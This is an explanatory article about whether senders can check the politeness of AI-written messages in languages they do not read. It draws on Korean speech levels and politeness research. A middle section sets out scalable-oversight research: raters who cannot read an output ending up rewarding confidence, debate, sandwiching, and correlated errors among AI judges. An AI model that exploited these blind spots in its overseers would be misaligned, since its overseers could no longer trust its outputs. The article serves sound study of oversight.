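# Checking the politeness and register of AI-written messages in a language or culture the sender does not know

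## What register and politeness are, and why a sender may be unable to check them

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation and a relationship, such as formal, neutral or intimate. Readers respond to it as well as to the content of a message, and people who share a language and a culture mostly get it right without thinking. But someone can now ask an AI chatbot or translation program to write to a reader whose language they do not speak or whose customs they do not know, and the program chooses the register along with the words. The sender can often check the facts in the result, such as a name, a date or a price, but may have no way of telling whether the message sounds rude, servile or too familiar.

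### One request in Korean

Suppose an English speaker who knows no Korean asks an AI system to write "Can you send me the report by Friday?" in Korean to a client in Seoul. Korean verbs take endings that set how formal and deferential a sentence is toward the person addressed, and each group of endings is called a speech level. Most modern conversation uses one of three levels.

| Speech level | The request | What the choice implies |
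|---|---|---|
| Hapsyo | 금요일까지 보고서를 보내 주실 수 있습니까? *Geumyoil-kkaji bogoseo-reul bonae jusil su itseumnikka?* | Formal respect: the two have just met, or the writer wants to show high regard |
| Haeyo | 금요일까지 보고서를 보내 주실 수 있어요? *Geumyoil-kkaji bogoseo-reul bonae jusil su isseoyo?* | Polite but relaxed: equals, or people in ordinary social dealings |
| Hae | 금요일까지 보고서를 보내 줄 수 있어? *Geumyoil-kkaji bogoseo-reul bonae jul su isseo?* | Intimacy: close friends or family |

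Word for word, all three versions say "Friday-by report send-for-me can", with the ending last and no word for "you". The hapsyo and haeyo versions include *-si-*, inside *jusil*, to show respect for the person who would send the report. The hae version omits it. The descriptions of the levels follow *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean-language car assistants by researchers at BMW and the South Korean university KAIST.

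Sending the hae version to a client the sender has never met would be a serious mistake, because people use that level with intimates and with those below them in rank. The choice between hapsyo and haeyo is less clear. A chapter in the edited volume *Exploring Korean Politeness Across Online and Offline Interactions* (Kim, 2024) analyses 65 online chats between a delivery-app company and the restaurants that use it. In one chat, a restaurant uses a haeyo ending to ask for a driver and, within the same minute, a hapsyo ending to report that no driver has come. Both levels are evidently normal in business messages, sometimes side by side.

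Three levels are also a simplification. Hanwool Choe's chapter in the same volume lists six, two honorific and four not, with four of the six in common use today. The request can also be phrased in other ways, and *Polite Request Levels in Korean*, an anonymous guide for learners, ranks ten, from an elaborate "would it be possible for you to" down to a bare "do it for me".

### Where the guess comes from

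The English sentence specifies none of this. Feely, Hasler and de Gispert (2019), in *Controlling Japanese Honorifics in English-to-Japanese Neural Machine Translation*, describe the same difficulty for Japanese, where every sentence needs a verb form that marks its level of politeness and the English original does not indicate which to use. They labelled the Japanese half of their training data as informal, polite or formal and put a matching tag in front of each English sentence, so that a user could later choose a level by adding its tag. The system then translated "There's nothing to apologize for" with *nai*, *arimasen* or *gozaimasen*, three forms of "there is not", depending on the tag.

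Without tags, the system defaulted to the politeness levels common in its training text, which had no connection with the eventual reader. One version, trained on film and television subtitles in which about 81% of sentences were informal, gave the informal *nai*. Another, trained on a mixed collection of web text in which 57% of sentences were polite, produced a polite form in the paper's example. Those are single sentences, but the test scores show the same pattern. Formal sentences made up less than 2% of every training set, and the untagged systems rarely matched a formal reference translation. Their F1 score for that level, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, never rose above 0.29. With tags, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.96.

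These are older translation systems. Current language models accept instructions in ordinary words, so the sender can write "this is for a client" or "keep it formal". Such instructions help, but they seldom give the model enough information to settle the right level of politeness. In *Understanding the Korean Language*, an Asia Society interview, the linguist Sonia Seo-young Chae says the level depends on the two people's relative status, how intimate they are, and how formal the occasion is. Status depends on things like age, job rank, school year and length of service. An English speaker may not know the client's age and probably wouldn't think to mention it. Koreans have difficulty with this too. Chae describes people who mostly try to avoid their boss because the boss is younger than they are.

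Unless the system adds a note, the sender receives one fluent Korean sentence with no indication that others were possible. Translating it back into English helps little, because all three versions translate to nearly the same question. Jeong and colleagues left the honorific levels out of the examples in one of their tables for this reason.

Being too formal is safer than being too casual, so a cautious sender might ask for the most formal version every time. According to Chae, teachers similarly advise foreign learners of Korean to keep to the hapsyo and haeyo levels. But Chae also warns that using the higher levels with everyone sacrifices intimacy. A client of ten years who suddenly receives a stiffly formal message may wonder what has gone wrong, and a sender who cannot read the message will not notice that it sounds distant.

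### Honorifics are only part of politeness

Speech levels belong to a wider class of forms called honorifics, which are words, endings or forms of address that mark respect or rank. Korean has honorifics for the person addressed and for the person mentioned. It also has a humble word for "I" (*jeo* instead of *na*) and often uses job titles where English uses "you". Many European languages have a similar but smaller set of choices. French has the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, German has *du* and *Sie*, and a writer who addresses one person directly can hardly avoid choosing between them. English has only "you". Its register can vary, from "Report by Friday?" to "I would be grateful to receive the report by Friday", but its grammar never requires the writer to mark the reader's rank or closeness.

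A Korean message can use honorifics and still be impolite. Choe cites earlier work by J. Hwang, who separated deference from politeness and found Korean utterances with every combination of the two. *Dangjang bonaesipsio*, "send it at once", has a correct hapsyo ending but is still a brusque order. The honorific level also doesn't reliably show the relationship between two people. Choe collected the text messages of a married couple of the same age who used honorific levels with each other, which most couples would not do. They explained that it was their habit and a way to show respect for each other as partners. A program that checked endings against a table of ages and ranks would wrongly flag those messages.

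Pragmatics is the study of what people mean and do with words in context, beyond what the sentence literally says. Its best-known theory of politeness is set out in *Politeness* (1987), by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. The theory starts from face, the public self-image that each person wants to keep up. Face includes the wish for other people's approval (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face). A face-threatening act, such as a request, refusal or disagreement, risks the other person's standing or freedom of action. Asking the client for a report by Friday is a mild example, because it makes a claim on the client's time.

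Brown and Levinson give the weight of such an act as a sum:

*W = D + P + R*

Here *D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, *P* is the hearer's power over the speaker, and *R* is how large an imposition the culture takes the act to be. As *W* grows, the speaker does more to soften the act. When *W* is low, a plain instruction is enough: "Send me the report by Friday." At a higher *W*, the speaker may use positive politeness, which shows closeness: "We're nearly there, so let's get that report in by Friday." Negative politeness, which avoids imposition, suits a higher *W* again: "I'm sorry to trouble you, but would it be possible to have the report by Friday?" When *W* is higher still, the speaker may only hint, "The board meets on Monday and I have no report yet", which the client can ignore without refusing anything. In the Korean example, "Can you send me the report by Friday?"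 gives the AI system no value for *D* or *P* and only a rough idea of *R*.

Critics have long objected that this scheme, which its makers presented as universal, is Western. It describes a person who weighs each act and freely chooses a strategy, whereas a Korean or Japanese speaker must use an honorific form because of who the listener is, even to remark on the weather. In another chapter of Kim's volume, Soung-U Kim and Lucien Brown interviewed Koreans of different ages about what politeness is. The interviewees said it comes mainly from care for the other person's feelings and comfort, and gave face a smaller role as a motive.

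A separate weakness is the assumption that more indirect requests sound more polite. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited*, a study of how American teachers hear Brazilian learners' English, describes a 1987 experiment by Shoshana Blum-Kulka in which Hebrew and English speakers rated conventionally indirect requests as the most polite, rather than indirect requests in general. In the delivery chats, indirect wording even irritated the restaurants. The company's agents tended to open with a roundabout promise, "We will see to it that the request is possible". The restaurants had food going cold and wanted a commitment, so they kept repeating their demands until the agents wrote "We will make the request" or "We are making the request". All three versions used the same speech level, hapsyo. Face and face-threatening acts remain useful terms for what is at stake in a message, but adding hedges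 is not enough to make a message safe.

### Two kinds of pragmatic failure

A pragmatic error is wording that is grammatical and factually correct but socially wrong for the reader or situation. Jenny Thomas's *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983) distinguishes two kinds of failure, and the difference matters when checking for them.

Pragmalinguistic failure occurs when a speaker picks words that do not carry the intended force, or a listener misreads the force of the wording. In Thomas's example, from English lessons in Russia, the teacher would ask, "Would you like to read?", and students would answer, "No, I wouldn't." The students did not mean to be rude. They took the teacher's request as a question about their preferences.

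Sociopragmatic failure means misjudging the social situation, such as how distant two people are, who has the right to ask what, or how big a favour is. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited* takes its example from Maria Economidou-Kogetsidis's research on emails that Greek-speaking students wrote in English to university staff. One student addresses a lecturer as "Mr.", asks directly whether the lecturer has talked to a colleague and what she replied, and closes with a thank-you. The email's meaning is clear, but the lecturer found it discourteous because the student wrote as one might write to a flatmate.

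Thomas conceded that the border between the two is blurred, and the Korean request is an example. If the client receives the hae version, the system may have misclassified the relationship as a friendship, or it may have classified the relationship correctly but produced the wrong ending. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell which happened, and so cannot tell whether the remedy is to give the system facts about the client or to improve its Korean.

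Recipients tend to forgive pragmatic failure less readily than bad grammar. Thomas explained that grammatical mistakes make a speaker look less than proficient, while pragmatic failure "reflects badly on him/her as a person". One of the American teachers in *Sociopragmatic failure revisited* took the learners' phrase "I didn't understand" as a sign of passivity, because it reported a problem without trying to solve it. The teacher thought an American would lean forward and say "Sorry?" The study has only three interviewees, all of whom had lived in Brazil for at least two years, so it cannot show how common such judgements are, but it does show that a listener can quickly judge someone's character from a phrase. With an AI-written message, the recipient would be judging the sender, who may never have read the phrase.

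### Who can check what

How much of this a sender can catch depends on two kinds of knowledge, of the language and of its social norms.

The English speaker in the Korean example cannot read the output at all. They know how long they have worked with the client, whether the last meeting was tense, and how much the report matters, often better than the AI system could, but they cannot tell whether the wording suits those circumstances.

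Other senders read the language but do not know its norms. In *Pragmatic flexibility in Australian learners' Korean apology strategies* (2026), Australian learners of Korean apologised to different people in role-plays. They tended to choose raised speech levels and the humble "I" even where native speakers would use only the casual forms. The learners knew the endings but used them to sound sorry, while native speakers choose the level according to the relationship, above all relative age. If a learner with that habit checked an AI-written apology to a close friend, they might well change a fitting hae sentence into one that sounds oddly distant. People who write good English to readers in an unfamiliar English-speaking country have a milder form of the same problem, and they may have less reason to suspect it because nothing on the page looks foreign to them.

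A sender who knows both the language and the norms can read the draft, notice a wrong ending and change it. The AI system saves this sender typing, and the risk is mainly that they check the draft too hastily.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI output that the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided. Researchers usually have in mind work beyond human expertise, but a sender who does not know Korean faces the same problem with a one-line AI-written email in that language. The problem is harder for tone, which seldom has a single right answer to test a method against.

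## Why standard methods of AI oversight struggle with tone

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used translation to show how supervision can fail even when an AI has learned everything the work requires. Suppose people have large amounts of text in English and in Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, but no translations between the two and nobody who reads both. A language model trained on all this text becomes fluent in each language. It should then be able to translate, at least roughly, or to explain in English that a Klingon phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty. The difficulty is training it to give the best explanation it can. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* sets out a similar problem mathematically for a real case, the communication of whales.

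### Feedback from a rater who cannot read the output

Developers commonly use human feedback to train models on tasks with no simple score. People compare two outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. In Christiano's case, the rater reads two fluent, plausible English explanations of the same Klingon sentence and has no basis for choosing the more accurate one. If the rater picks at random, the choices carry no information about Klingon. If the rater tends to prefer the more confident explanation, training will produce more confident explanations, whether or not they are correct.

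The English speaker writing to a client in Seoul is in much the same position. Suppose the AI system offers two Korean drafts, labeled "respectful" and "respectful but warm". The sender can decide which label suits the client but cannot tell whether either draft fits its label, so a thumbs-up for the second draft mostly rewards an appealing English label.

The sender's own approval is poor evidence about the tone of a particular Korean message. Models may still write Korean well, because the companies that build them can hire Korean readers as raters. But those raters have never met the client, so their judgment is limited too.

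### Debate over a shade of meaning

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to help a human judge supervise AI systems that know more than the judge does. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which has the better case. The method is most promising when the systems can narrow a large disagreement to a small one that the judge can check. If they dispute the total of a forty-line invoice, they can compare running totals until they find the first line where the totals differ, and the judge can check that line with a calculator. If they dispute what a program does, the judge can run it on an input for which they predict different results.

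Christiano saw no small step that would settle a dispute between two debaters over whether the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" or "minor success". Each could cite phrases that contain the word, but no single phrase would be decisive, so the judge would have to average weak evidence over many of them. To interpret any one phrase, the debaters would also have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as contentious. The model may also be unable to produce the texts it learned the word from, just as someone who speaks good Spanish has a feel for a word without remembering the conversations and books that gave it to them.

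A dispute about tone has the same structure. Suppose the sender is about to use hapsyo, the formal speech level, to ask a client of ten years for a report. One AI system argues that the client will find the request respectful, and the other that it will seem cold. The sender can easily check in a Korean textbook that *-seumnikka* is a hapsyo ending, but it is harder to check how the client will take it. The first system might cite the restaurant's chat with the delivery company, which mixed haeyo and hapsyo, as evidence that hapsyo is ordinary in business. The second could point out that the restaurant used hapsyo in that chat for the complaint. To weigh this evidence, the sender would need to know how the rest of the exchange sounded, what restaurants usually write, and whether writing to a delivery company is comparable to writing to a client of ten years, and every further example would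 raise similar questions.

Christiano tentatively proposed training a helper model whose explanations let an English speaker predict the next word of a Klingon text. The real text shows whether each prediction was right, so the helper would have to supply useful information. For tone, one might score explanations by how well they let an English speaker predict Korean recipients' replies. But a helper could pass this test by giving the predictions without explaining anything. Ruling that out requires assumptions about which helpers to prefer, and Christiano had no credible way to specify them.

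The argument so far rests on an imagined case. In a related experiment, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, had pairs of small language models debate whether characters in short stories behaved acceptably by the etiquette of 75 countries. Debate was more accurate than the single-model baselines in 20 of 21 pairings. However, every debater received the relevant rule of etiquette along with the story, and a sender abroad lacks that rule. Supplying it raised one model's accuracy from 51% to 69% even without debate. When the two debaters still disagreed, a larger language model decided. That model scored 79% on its own when given the same rule, and the debates reached its score in only two pairings. So models can correct each other on manners, but the experiment did not include a human judge who did not know the norm.

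### Fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. The invoice and the program are crisp tasks, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research, but the distinction also applies to tone.

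Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how, and Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Writing a polite Korean email can be either kind of task, depending on whether the person checking it reads Korean and knows how Koreans write to clients.

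When human judgement is flawed in this way, training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes raters notice and leave those they miss, though this is an inference from how the training works. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may not think to look for. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of inferring what a speaker means, gives some evidence of this in language. On long dialogues, models' wrong answers were literal readings more often than people's wrong answers were.

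### Asking a second AI system

A sender who doubts a draft can ask other chatbots whether it sounds respectful. They may all say yes and be wrong, because systems trained on similar data by similar methods may make the same mistake. Researchers have measured how often this happens on other tasks.

For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept a false claim as

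*FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each chatbot passes 10% of cold messages as respectful. If their errors were independent, only 1% of cold messages would get past both. In one of their set-ups, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, which would raise the figure to about 4.2%, and 0.26 between models from different families, which would raise it to about 3.3%. Lowering each checker's error rate to 5% would help more than using different families, since only about 2% of cold messages would then get past both checkers, even if they were from the same family.

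The measured benefit of mixing model families was small and inconsistent. With one method of reading the models' internal judgements, the false agreement rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them.

For larger panels, a standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent judges:

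*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that picked the better of two chatbot responses.

| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
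| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models in the last row were each right 91–93% of the time, so their agreement is still some evidence that a judgment is correct. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

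None of these panels judged politeness, so applying their figures to tone is again an inference. *VakyArth* (2026), a test of pragmatics in Indian languages, is more relevant. All four models it tested failed the same 24.7% of one type of question, and the share rose to 41.7% on social pragmatics. However, some of those questions may have debatable answers.

Looking for contradictions helps only partly. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two checkers accept both statements, they must share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which statement is true. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct ones, so the test misses the error. Statements about tone also rarely form such pairs, since "the message is respectful"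 and "the message is cold" may both be true.

Research on AI judges of translation is more encouraging. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), an AI judge scored how well translations into five languages followed instructions about audience and purpose. The judge's scores for this had an average correlation of 0.67 with human scores, compared with 0.80 for general translation quality. This makes the judge useful for comparing systems, but it could still badly misjudge single messages.

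Passages that depend on cultural knowledge seem harder to check. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), an AI judge reviewed translations of a Russian film and raised complaints about 73% of eleven culturally significant passages. A second AI model compared those complaints with the difficulties experts had identified and judged that only 16% matched. A model that writes a language well may also be unable to check it reliably. *M-GATE* (2026) found that models that translated competently were near chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and tended to accept errors.

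### Korean has millions of readers

One objection is that none of this is scalable oversight. Nobody in Christiano's example reads both languages, and the example was meant to prepare for AI systems that know things no human does. Hiring better-informed raters would not solve that problem, but it would work for the Korean email, which millions of people could judge at a glance.

The judges do not need to be bilingual. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) compared evaluators who saw only a translation with evaluators who also saw the source, and found comparable results.

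Human experts can judge whether Korean is polite, so an oversight method that works for it might still fail where no expert exists. But oversight also depends on what the person in charge can judge, and the sender may have no Korean reader to ask before the message has to go out. Professional checking is slow even for people who can pay for it. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) recruited professional evaluators to look for errors that included mismatched register. Few completed the work, and the paper concludes that such evaluation is demanding and hard to delegate. *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) notes that bilingual evaluators are scarce for less common language pairs.

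Tone is also a useful subject for research because experts are available to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on tasks that experts find easy to supervise and non-experts find hard. Researchers can then give non-experts some form of help and use the experts' verdicts to check whether it worked.

### Sandwiching

Cotra introduced this design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, using any techniques the researchers can devise, and the aim is to match what the more capable group would achieve. One of Cotra's three examples is translation between English and French, with supervisors who are fluent in one language and have little more than a dictionary for the other. *Confirmation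 bias* (2025) cites a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell as an earlier hint of the idea.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a procedure. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced its output is good. Experts evaluate the result only after that, comparing it with what careful expert supervision would have produced. If the non-experts were wrong to be convinced, the researchers revise the technique and start again.

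Until that final step, the non-experts may not use any expert help, including written materials. For Korean, a strict version of this rule would forbid textbooks and grammar guides. The restriction makes sense as practice for supervising AI systems that know things no expert has written down, but there is no reason to forbid these materials when testing a tool for ordinary senders.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first, simplified experiment in which participants answered 100 difficult multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment used an answer key instead of experts,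 and the results cover only four people per task. The researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each group for doing too well unaided, since that person might have had relevant expertise. A study of Korean messages would need a similar check for participants who know more Korean than they report.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to software design. Its system asks a non-expert easy, mostly multiple-choice questions about a planned website, then writes the specification. With one model, the specification met 55% of the requirements, compared with 36% after free conversation. Most of the users were simulated, and an AI judge did most of the scoring.

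The same approach could draw out what a sender knows about the client, but the sender still couldn't tell whether the Korean wording reflected it.

Neither of these experiments involved tone, although researchers have run related ones with people who cannot read a translation. In a sandwiching test of politeness, English speakers might read a description of a relationship and choose one of several Korean drafts, with or without an aid. Korean–English bilinguals would make the same choices, and a separate group of Korean readers would then rate every chosen draft. If unaided participants picked an acceptable draft 50% of the time, aided participants 70% and bilinguals 90%, the aid would have closed half the gap.

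The readers would sometimes disagree, so researchers would need a rule, such as counting a draft as acceptable when most readers would be content to receive it. Even then, the readers would only be imagining how a client would react, and a real client of ten years might react differently.

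## Studies of how recipients judge machine-translated and non-native messages

Thomas's point that bad grammar reflects on a speaker's skill and pragmatic failure on their character suggests that people who send messages they cannot read can be less likely to hear about errors of politeness than errors of grammar. A client in Seoul who finds a misspelled word in an email sees a mistake and may point it out. A client who receives a request in the intimate hae level may see only bad manners, and few people tell a business contact that an email was rude. They are more likely to reply coolly or late, which the sender can attribute to a busy week. The sender doesn't learn that the AI system chose the wrong ending, and will probably use the same system for the next message.

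The contrast between grammar and manners may be less sharp than Thomas suggested. In *When collaboration fails*, participants read or heard short conversations containing a mispronunciation, a wrong word or a pragmatic error, and then judged the speakers. All three kinds of error lowered their opinion of whoever made them. Pragmatic errors also lowered their opinion of the other person in the conversation, perhaps because an onlooker cannot tell whether the speaker said the wrong thing or the listener misunderstood it.

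### Ninety emails that ask for something

To measure a misunderstanding about tone, researchers have to ask both the writer, who knows what tone they intended, and the reader, who knows how it came across. *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication* (Lim, Cosley and Fussell, 2022) did this with emails that make a request. The researchers recruited 37 people who spoke only English and 45 native speakers of Chinese at a large American university. The scenarios included asking a boss for a week off to attend a friend's wedding abroad and asking an apartment management office to cancel a recycling fine. The Chinese speakers wrote half of their emails in English and half in Chinese, and Microsoft's Bing Translator translated the Chinese ones into English.

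The researchers then picked 90 emails, 30 of each kind, and showed them to 225 people in the United States who spoke only English. Each reader imagined being the recipient and rated six emails, two of each kind.

Writers had rated their own emails on twelve seven-point scales, such as impolite to polite, and readers used the same scales. The average of six scales gave a politeness score, and the average of four others, such as shy to bold and indirect to direct, gave a boldness score. The measure of misunderstanding was the distance between the two people's scores:

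*gap = |reader's score − writer's score|*

The gap is 2 if a writer intends a politeness of 6 and the reader perceives a 4, or the reverse. The researchers left out the last two scales, informal to formal and undemanding to demanding, because these overlapped with both scores. The gaps therefore do not directly measure formality, although it is a large part of register.

| Measure | Native English writers | Chinese writers in English | Machine-translated from Chinese | Effect size |
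|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness gap | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.65 | .10 |
| Boldness gap | 1.29 | 1.36 | 1.72 | .10 |
| Clarity | 5.93 | 5.69 | 4.48 | .49 |
| Appropriateness | 5.30 | 4.92 | 4.07 | .32 |
| Liking of the sender | 4.86 | 4.60 | 4.10 | .18 |
| Willingness to accept the request | 5.43 | 5.29 | 4.66 | .17 |

The effect size here is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the kind of email after accounting for the other factors. By convention, .01 is small, .06 is medium and .14 is large. Machine translation therefore had a medium effect on how well readers understood the intended tone, and a large effect on how much they liked the sender and whether they would agree to the request.

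Readers also misjudged how polite native writers meant to be, by 1.32 points, so translation added only about a third of a point to the error. But the errors for translated emails did not cancel out. On average, readers judged these emails 0.59 points less polite than the writers intended, compared with 0.11 points for native emails. They judged emails the Chinese speakers wrote in English themselves as very slightly more polite than intended.

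Some of the lost goodwill probably came from unclear writing rather than bad manners. Translated emails were much harder to understand, and translation affected clarity far more than tone. Clarity also correlated more strongly with liking (0.59) than the politeness gap did (−0.33). Readers may well think less of someone whose request is hard to follow.

Readers preferred the Chinese speakers' own English to the translated emails on every measure, even though it contained more grammatical errors. The checking program Grammarly found an average of 3.0 errors in the emails the Chinese speakers wrote in English, compared with 1.6 in the translated emails, about the same as in the native ones. Lim and colleagues suspect that even imperfect attempts at English politeness convey more than correct grammar does. But Chinese speakers who had lived in English-speaking countries for two years or less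 conveyed their politeness no better in their own English than through the translator.

The study cannot test Thomas's distinction directly because its measure of liking combined statements about the sender's competence with statements about, for example, wanting a friendly chat with them. These were combined because readers' answers to them were correlated. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) uses separate scales for an author's competence, goodwill and trustworthiness. Scales like these could show whether a badly judged translation makes its sender look unskilled or unkind.

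### Allowances for a non-native writer

All of these figures are averages over three groups of readers, and Lim and colleagues gave each group different information. One group saw English names such as Alex and learned nothing about the writers' backgrounds. A second group learned whether each writer was a native speaker and saw Chinese names on the emails by Chinese writers. The third group also saw a box around each translated email, showing that Bing had translated it from Chinese.

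Readers clearly made allowances once they knew. Over all the emails, liking of the sender rose from 4.07 in the first group to 4.76 in the second, and willingness to accept the request from 4.71 to 5.30. Ratings of native speakers' emails did not change significantly, so the improvement came from the other emails. The first group rated translated emails 1.05 points less polite than intended, compared with 0.26 points in the second group.

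When readers knew that the writer was not a native speaker, the emails that Chinese speakers wrote in English themselves no longer scored significantly lower than the native emails on any measure. Translated emails improved but still scored lower on every measure. Also telling readers about the Bing translation made no measurable difference, possibly because those who knew the writer was not a native speaker already suspected a translation.

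The smaller politeness gap could reflect readers' generosity rather than a better understanding of the emails. Most writers intended to be fairly polite, with an average of 5.14 out of 7, so a reader who gave every foreign writer an extra point for politeness would come closer to that intention without picking up anything more from the email. The sender would benefit about as much either way, but such generosity would not help a reader tell a warm message from a merely correct one.

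If the finding holds more widely, a sender could add a line such as "I don't speak Korean, so please excuse any mistakes." The recipient could then attribute a wrong speech level to the sender's lack of Korean instead of rudeness. The line may matter more as translations become fluent, because a recipient who sees no other mistakes has little reason to suspect that the sender doesn't know the language.

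But readers in an online experiment lose nothing by being generous. Lim and colleagues cite field experiments in which job applicants with foreign-sounding names received fewer callbacks, and people with ethnic names who were looking for a roommate received fewer replies, even when they wrote in correct English. They also cite a study of tour reviews in which about 70% of American participants chose not to read the machine-translated ones. A client who already knows and likes the sender is probably closer to the readers in the email experiment than to an employer sorting through strangers' applications, but none of these studies included such a client.

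Native speakers' ratings of non-native replies also differ between studies. In 1994 Adam Jaworski reported how 72 Polish students of English replied when an examiner greeted them with "How are you?" at an oral exam. Native speakers rated 45.8% of the replies as worse than "somewhat OK", and about 30% as good or native-like. Shleykina (2021), in *Pragmatic failure revisited*, repeated the study with 85 Russian students and expected similar failures, but native speakers rated 70.6% of the replies as good or native-like and only 8.2% as worse than "somewhat OK". The lowest ratings went to silence, apparent mishearings and one student who said "I'd rather not say."

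The raters may account for much of the Russian students' apparent advantage over the Polish students. "I'm fine" averaged 3.25 out of 5 in the Polish study and 4.8 in the Russian one. "I am trembling" scored 2 in the Polish study, while "I am shaking" scored 3.2 in the Russian one. Shleykina had also trained the raters and explained the setting to them beforehand, which would not happen with an ordinary recipient.

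Even after that training, the five raters, all graduate students at a North American university, disagreed. Four accepted replies such as "I'm very nervous. I think I will not pass", while one thought it wrong to answer an examiner's greeting that way. One rater insisted that only a positive word followed by thanks was fully appropriate, and marked a plain "Fine" down for rudeness. A reply to a greeting can be a fixed formula, so it should be among the easier things to judge. Opinions about an email that asks for a favour may well vary more, and a sender who gets a good reaction from one Korean client cannot safely assume that the next will react the same way.

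### Conversations through a translator

People in a chat can question each other, so translation errors are more likely to be discovered than in email, where a reader may form an opinion and never mention it. In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) set up 19 role-played conversations through Google Translate. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Igbo or Tagalog. They played a landlord and a tenant discussing repairs, a client and a cleaner discussing safety, or a parent interviewing a nanny. The English speaker always had the more powerful role.

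Participants saw their own messages and translations of their partner's, and marked confusing ones with an emoji that the partner could not see. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each participant and showed them the whole conversation with the original messages. The participant writing in the other language also knew English and could point out translation errors.

Participants mostly judged a translation by whether it read smoothly and fitted the conversation. They caught broken sentences and untranslated words this way but missed errors that happened to make sense. In one interview for a nanny job, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny could use an allergy injector. The Igbo speaker took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn and replied, "I can handle them." The parent was satisfied and moved on. At the start of the debriefing,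 the Igbo speaker said he had understood everything.

When participants noticed a problem, they usually didn't ask about it. By the researchers' rough count, they ignored the confusing part 60 times, guessed at its meaning 21 times and asked for clarification 20 times. If the reply was vague but plausible, the original sender assumed the message had been understood. One Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, and the translator produced "I have a night time." The partner guessed that he was available at night, and neither of them found out during the chat that a friendly remark had been mistranslated.

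Problems with tone were frequent in all four language pairs, and participants often felt that something was wrong. They described messages as abrupt, demanding, blaming, disrespectful and even flirtatious, but found it hard to tell whether the tone came from the translator or the other person.

The clearest case involved an English speaker who played a landlord. When some Igbo words came through untranslated, he assumed that the tenant's message was fine and the software had failed. Later the tenant wrote, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?", which the software translated as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." The landlord assumed the tenant had meant this and was surprised that a tenant would speak that way. In another conversation, the translator garbled a simple clarifying question, and the Igbo speaker concluded that his partner was tired of talking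 to him.

These participants knew that a machine was translating, and they still blamed each other. Similarly, Lim and colleagues found that a notice about translation did not make readers more generous. A reader can know that a message was translated without knowing which sentence the translator distorted. In an earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, which both papers cite, however, people blamed their partner less for misunderstandings when they believed that the chat went through a translator. Robertson and Díaz suggest that fluent translation makes people forget about the software, so the effect may weaken as translations improve.

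People changed their tone further as they tried to cope with the translator. A Spanish speaker wrote more formally because the translated messages sounded formal to him. An English speaker kept simplifying a request so that the translator would get it right. He said he would normally have asked, "can you please clean the building for me", but ended up telling the cleaner that he wanted the building cleaned by the next day.

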